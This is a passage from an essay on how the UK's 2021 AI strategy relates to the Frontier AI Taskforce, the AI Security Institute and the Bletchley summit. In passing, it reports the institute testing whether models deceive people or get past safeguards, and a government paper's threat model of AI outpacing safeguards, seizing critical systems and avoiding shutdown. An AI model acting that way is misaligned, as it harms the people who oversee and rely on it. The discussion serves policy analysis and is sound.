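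This is the easiest of the 2021 commitments to trace to the AI Safety Institute, because it led to a review, then a budget, then a machine. But it came from the strategy's investment pillar, and safety researchers in government benefited from it only later.

### What changed in November 2023

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023, a week before the summit, and the Taskforce became the institute in November. The most important change was that the work no longer had an implied end date. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. This was close to the horizon scanning of the 2021 strategy, but the institute would test models itself as well as follow what others were doing.

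By February 2024 the institute's testing covered four areas. Researchers looked at whether models made chemical, biological or cyber attacks easier; how they affected individuals and society; whether they could act autonomously, including by deceiving people or building more powerful models; and how well developers' safeguards withstood attempts to bypass them. The institute was also planning more fundamental safety research, and it provided the staff for an international scientific report that Bengio chaired.

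The institute had no regulatory powers. It could ask for a model, test it and report its findings, but could not order a company to hand one over or delay a release. The Taskforce had gained access to models more slowly than the announcements implied. In June 2023 ministers reported that leading companies had agreed to give it early or priority access, but at the end of October it was still working with them "to secure" that access. Nine companies agreed around the summit to let governments test new models before and after release. The following February, Hogarth reported that testing before release had begun, but did not name the models.

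The government left the public-sector work, and the job of strengthening British AI capability, with policy officials in DSIT rather than moving them to the institute. Under the April 2023 timetable, the first pilots should have started by late October, but none of the three progress reports mentions one. Departments may well have run AI pilots under other headings, but the Taskforce never reached the second half of Hogarth's sequence.

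### The institute in late 2026

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. It has since continued to study social questions such as how chatbots persuade people, and its most prominent warning so far is about losing control of AI. This work does not really support the view of some people that the new name signalled a retreat from safety.

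That warning came in a letter to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, dated 29 November 2026. Burnham read part of it to MPs the next day, in a session that Byrne (2026) transcribed in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), existing safety methods had "significant limitations", and there was no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems. In 2021 the government could only say that it took such a risk seriously, but now it had its own researchers to describe it. Burnham credited Sunak with founding the institute.

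Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the institute's directors, sent the letter. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that an earlier interim director had been chief AI officer at GCHQ. Jade Leung joined the Taskforce from OpenAI in October 2023 and became the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she left both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 and became vice-chair. She also advises the AI Taskforce, a team at the centre of government that is separate from the Frontier AI Taskforce.

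The institute's funding is harder to determine. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) refers to £500 million in the latest Budget, on top of £200 million in the last Spending Review. The £500 million must also fund AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, and Downing Street did not give the institute's share.

The institute's legal position has hardly changed since 2023. The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of DSIT, so ministers could merge or close it without an Act of Parliament. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and building testing software that several other countries' institutes now use.

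Even so, the institute relied on companies' goodwill for access. The danger of this became clear in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to ensure US systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

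The Trump administration reversed its request after 17 days (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). A British law would not have fully solved the problem, because American companies would then have faced conflicting demands from two governments. But it would have given them a legal reason, which they currently lack, to cooperate with the British government.

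Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to depend less on early access. They suggest that it help British testing firms grow, and that it do more research on subjects such as identifying and tracing AI agents. The institute already tests models that anyone can download, which requires nobody's permission. In one such study, it found that the latest open Chinese models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. These tests help it judge how soon dangerous abilities will spread, but they can't replace testing the most advanced models before their release.

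## Who stayed in post, and whether the 2021 strategy led to Bletchley

If the strategy's concern about AGI led to the Bletchley summit, it probably did so through someone involved in both. Such continuity was unlikely, because between September 2021 and November 2023 Britain had three prime ministers and AI policy moved to a new department. The table lists who held the main posts when the government published the strategy, the policy paper and the white paper, and when it held the summit.

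| Post | 22 September 2021 | 18 July 2022 | 29 March 2023 | 1–2 November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Minister | Boris Johnson | Boris Johnson | Rishi Sunak | Rishi Sunak |
| Secretaries of state responsible for AI | Nadine Dorries (DCMS), Kwasi Kwarteng (BEIS) | Nadine Dorries, Kwasi Kwarteng | Michelle Donelan (DSIT) | Michelle Donelan |
| Digital minister | Chris Philp | Damian Collins | Paul Scully | Paul Scully |
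| Science minister | George Freeman | Vacant | George Freeman | George Freeman |
| AI minister | No such post | No such post | Viscount Camrose | Viscount Camrose |
| Permanent secretary (BEIS, then DSIT) | Sarah Munby | Sarah Munby | Sarah Munby | Sarah Munby |
| Government chief scientific adviser | Patrick Vallance | Patrick Vallance | Patrick Vallance | Angela McLean |
| Head of the Office for AI | Sana Khareghani | Khareghani or Cannicott | Sam Cannicott | Probably Sam Cannicott |

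### The ministers

Most of the ministers who launched the strategy had only just taken up their posts. Johnson reshuffled his government on 15 September 2021, a week before publication, and Dorries replaced Oliver Dowden as culture secretary. Philp and Freeman started two days later. The UK government's *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for Tech and the Digital Economy* page lists the Office for AI among the digital minister's duties, and its *Parliamentary Under Secretary of State (Minister for Science, Research and Innovation)* page lists it among the science minister's, "joint with DCMS". Philp had been in the job for five days when he spoke at the launch, in remarks that the Global Government Forum quoted. Having started so recently, he, Dorries and Freeman can have had little to do with a sentence on page 60 of the strategy.

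Only Freeman was still doing a similar job at the time of the summit. The UK government's *George Freeman MP* page lists him as science minister from 17 September 2021 to 7 July 2022 and again from 26 October 2022 to 13 November 2023. He resigned in protest at Johnson's actions, according to Research Professional News' *One of the UK’s two new science ministers talks Horizon Europe*, and Sunak brought him back. By the summit, though, AI had its own minister, Camrose, who had taken a newly created post covering AI and intellectual property in March 2023, as CITMA's *Peer appointed as IP Minister* (2023) reported. Freeman left the government eleven days after the summit, as did Scully, who had been digital minister since 27 October 2022, according to the UK government's *Paul Scully* page.

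The vacancies of July 2022 may help to explain that month's thin documents. On 18 July Johnson was leaving office, and Collins had been digital minister for ten days, according to the UK government's *Damian Collins* page. There was no science minister until 7 September, the date Cliffipedia's *Minister of State for Science, Research and Innovation* gives for Nusrat Ghani's appointment. Officials must have written most of the Action Plan before the government collapsed, but few ministers were well placed to ask them what had happened to the work on long-term safety.

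Others stayed in government, or returned to it, in different jobs. Sunak was Chancellor when the strategy appeared. He left that post on 5 July 2022 and became Prime Minister on 25 October (UK government, *The Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP*). There is no sign that he took an interest in the AGI passage as Chancellor. Philp moved to the Treasury, the Cabinet Office and then the Home Office (UK government, *The Rt Hon Chris Philp MP*), so he was a minister during the summit but had no AI brief.

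Donelan was a universities minister in September 2021. The UK government's *The Rt Hon Michelle Donelan* page lists her as education secretary for two days in July 2022, culture secretary from that September, and head of the new science department (DSIT) from 7 February 2023. She was on maternity leave from 28 April to 20 July 2023, and the government's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology (maternity cover)* page lists Chloe Smith as her cover. Smith was therefore in charge of DSIT when Sunak announced the summit and when the government appointed Hogarth, which is one reason to think the push for a summit came more from Downing Street than from the department.

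Dowden is the most promising link among the ministers. He was culture secretary for nearly all of the time that officials were preparing the strategy, and left a week before it came out. The UK government's *The Rt Hon Oliver Dowden CBE MP* page shows that he returned to the Cabinet Office in October 2022 and became Deputy Prime Minister on 21 April 2023, as the government's interest in AI risk was growing. He could have carried concern about AI risk from one period to the other, but the only evidence is that he had the opportunity.

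### The officials and advisers

Munby is the only person who appears in every column. According to the UK government's *Sarah Munby* page, she led BEIS from July 2020 and DSIT from its creation. But her work at BEIS ranged from employment law to offshore wind, so her long service is weak evidence that she gave much thought to AGI in 2021.

Vallance was chief scientific adviser until the end of March 2023, so the white paper came out in his last week. McLean, the chief scientist at the Ministry of Defence, took over on 1 April (Markson, 2023, *Angela McLean named first female government chief scientific adviser*). Vallance returned in July 2024 as Labour's science minister and stepped down in July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*).

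Burnham abolished DSIT that same month, about three and a half years after it was created. AI strategy and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office under its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), so the institute's description of itself as a DSIT directorate is out of date.

Cannicott replaced Khareghani as head of the Office for AI at some point between the strategy and the white paper. Khareghani, a computer scientist, had led the office since 2018, when Research Professional News reported her appointment. Cannicott came from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and had earlier worked in New Zealand's civil service, according to the OECD's *Sam Cannicott* page. Neither that page nor CogX's *Sana Khareghani* gives a date for the handover.

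The AI Council seems to have faded out. It was still giving advice in 2023, when it published its paper on foundation models. But on 19 September that year, a minister named the Taskforce's seven outside and security advisers in a long statement on AI policy, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, and did not mention the Council.

### The people who arrived in 2023

The people most closely associated with the summit were new to AI policy. Nitarshan Rajkumar, DSIT's only frontier AI researcher before Hogarth arrived, had paused his PhD to join in April 2023. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's first report, Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar had "materially influenced" the government's investment in frontier AI safety. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) called him a leading figure behind the summit. It also reported that he had served for two years when he left in August 2024,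 which would mean he started in 2022. Both start dates could be right if he gave advice before joining full-time.

Ollie Ilott, the Taskforce's director, came from Downing Street, where he had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office. Before that, he had worked on Covid strategy and Brexit. Matt Clifford had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which helps people start technology companies, and chaired ARIA, a government agency that funds ambitious research. He became one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit and vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board.

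This group stayed in AI policy longer than the ministers of 2021 did. Clifford went on to advise Keir Starmer, Sunak's successor, until July 2025, according to *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025). Ilott became interim director general for AI in August 2025, with the institute among his responsibilities, according to the UK government's *Ollie Ilott* page.

### The summit

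Sunak and Donelan chaired the meeting at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes its purpose as finding next steps for "the safe development of frontier AI". Ministers had published five objectives in September: to get governments to agree on the risks, set up a process for working together, decide what companies should do, find areas for joint research, and show how safe AI could be used for good. They limited the agenda to risks that the most powerful systems created or made much worse, such as easier access to information that could undermine biosecurity.

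Twenty-eight countries and the European Union took part, including the United States, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. On the second day a smaller group discussed safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten governments, including Britain's but not China's, along with the EU and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. It lists Google and Google DeepMind separately among its ten companies, which probably explains why Hogarth counted nine.

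A week before the summit, the government published a set of papers on risk. They included previously classified information, which Hogarth called an unusual decision. Officials at the Government Office for Science, McLean's department, produced one of them, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), after consulting more than 50 experts between April and September. They concluded there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat, but that many experts thought this highly unlikely. To pose such a threat, AI systems would have to outpace the safeguards against them, gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off.

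The paper also estimated when AGI might arrive, which the 2021 strategy had not done. Surveys from 2011 to 2022 had put a 50% chance of human-level AI at dates between 2040 and 2068. The experts consulted gave answers from 2025 to never, and several people at the leading laboratories thought that some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years. Officials warned that many who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in it. They also doubted that the concept was useful, because a system that was superhuman at a few tasks and poor at others would not count as AGI but could still do great harm. The paper was not a statement of government policy, though its reasoning fits the text that ministers negotiated.

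In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, governments recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They also named "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which is close to what the British government had meant by "non-aligned" in 2021. The declaration does not mention AGI or existential risk.

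The main difference is when governments expected the danger. The 2021 strategy treated it as a long-term risk from a hypothetical technology, with unforeseeable consequences. At Bletchley, governments saw it in models that companies were already building, singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and called it "especially urgent" to understand the risks better. They also said developers had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, whereas the 2021 passages mostly concerned what the British state would do.

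Just before the Bletchley summit opened, more than a hundred organisations, academics and campaigners signed an open letter to Sunak, coordinated by the Trades Union Congress and two digital rights groups. They objected that the government was concentrating on remote dangers and giving a leading role to the companies that built the systems, while people already affected by algorithms at work or in dealings with the police had little say.

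The organisers answered that other people were dealing with present harms. The Government Office for Science called the importance of reducing them "very substantial" but left them out because many other publications covered them. Ministers pointed to existing work at the UN, the OECD, the G7 and the G20. The Declaration lists fairness, bias and privacy among issues that are "critically important". In a later statement on the UK Parliament website, the government told MPs that it had gathered views from hundreds of people and organisations in Britain beforehand.

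This is a reasonable defence of having one meeting on one subject. It is less convincing on participation, because consulting people in advance did not give them a seat in the session on testing. The charge of speculation is weaker now that the institute has used its own research to warn a prime minister about loss of control. Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained in 2023 of "wild speculations" in AI safety but hoped that the new institute would supply hard data.

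### People, commitments and wording

The Office for AI is the most likely link in personnel between the strategy and the summit. It published the strategy, was responsible for the white paper that named existential risk from AGI, and then helped to set up the Taskforce, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Sam Cannicott* page. But the office had a new head by then, and the Taskforce turned to safety only when Hogarth and the other newcomers arrived. The strategy does not identify who drafted its AGI passage. If that person was still in the office in 2023, the case for influence would be much stronger, because an official can bring up an old commitment in a meeting without leaving a public record.

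The strategy's commitments are weaker evidence that it led to Bletchley. The computing review led to machines that safety researchers could use, but it was meant to promote growth. The central AI risk function resembled the promised horizon scanning, but in the September 2023 statement the minister presented it as a step in carrying out the white paper and did not mention the 2021 strategy. The promise to evaluate technical expertise in government had no visible effect before 2023.

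Similar wording is also weak evidence that the strategy led to Bletchley. "Catastrophic" and "alignment" appear in both 2021 and 2023, but researchers had used both words for years, and officials who consulted those researchers would have picked them up again without reading the strategy. The wording in the Declaration that most plausibly came from the strategy is "pro-innovation", which was part of the strategy's case for growth. It had been the British government's favourite description of its AI policy since the ministers' foreword in 2021, and in the Declaration governments agreed to consider the importance of "a pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation.

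### The events of 2022 and 2023

The rival explanation is that ministers reacted to developments in AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4, a much more capable model, on 14 March 2023. The open letter calling for a pause followed about a week later. At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said he had left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

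On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Downing Street listed existential threats among the risks they had discussed. Six days later all three men, along with Hinton and Bengio, signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Sunak announced the summit on 7 June.

The timing strongly favours this explanation. In the fourteen months between the strategy and ChatGPT, the government reported no work specifically on the risk of AGI. It announced a summit just over six months after ChatGPT's release. Only ten weeks before that announcement, on 29 March, ministers had called existential risk from AGI improbable and specific regulation of foundation models premature. The 2021 strategy did not change between then and June.

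The participants' own accounts support the same conclusion. The Government Office for Science wrote that "the rapid developments seen in 2022 and 2023" had intensified the debate about AGI. Ministers told Parliament in September 2023 of "growing concern" about frontier models. Hogarth, explaining why government needed technical experts, quoted Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who had said in May 2023 that nobody in government could get AI right. None of them mentioned the 2021 strategy. This omission is only weak evidence, because Hogarth had not been in government in 2021 and ministers rarely credit a predecessor's documents.

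The effect of outside advocacy is harder to separate from that of events, since people listened to the advocates because of the models. Those advocates included the laboratory heads who warned Sunak about extinction, whose companies would benefit if he believed their products were that powerful. The Government Office for Science gave much the same caution about predictions of AGI.

Events alone do not explain why Britain called the summit, since every government saw ChatGPT. Sunak's interest, DeepMind's presence in London, and the Oxford and Cambridge researchers who had been pressing officials about extreme risks for years must all have helped. Some of the same people were close to government in both 2021 and 2023. Demis Hassabis, who had contributed to the AI Council's roadmap and endorsed the strategy in 2021, attended the meeting with Sunak in May 2023 and welcomed the institute that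 November. The AGI passage and the summit may both have come from officials and ministers listening to this community, in which case the passage could have anticipated Bletchley without doing much to bring it about.
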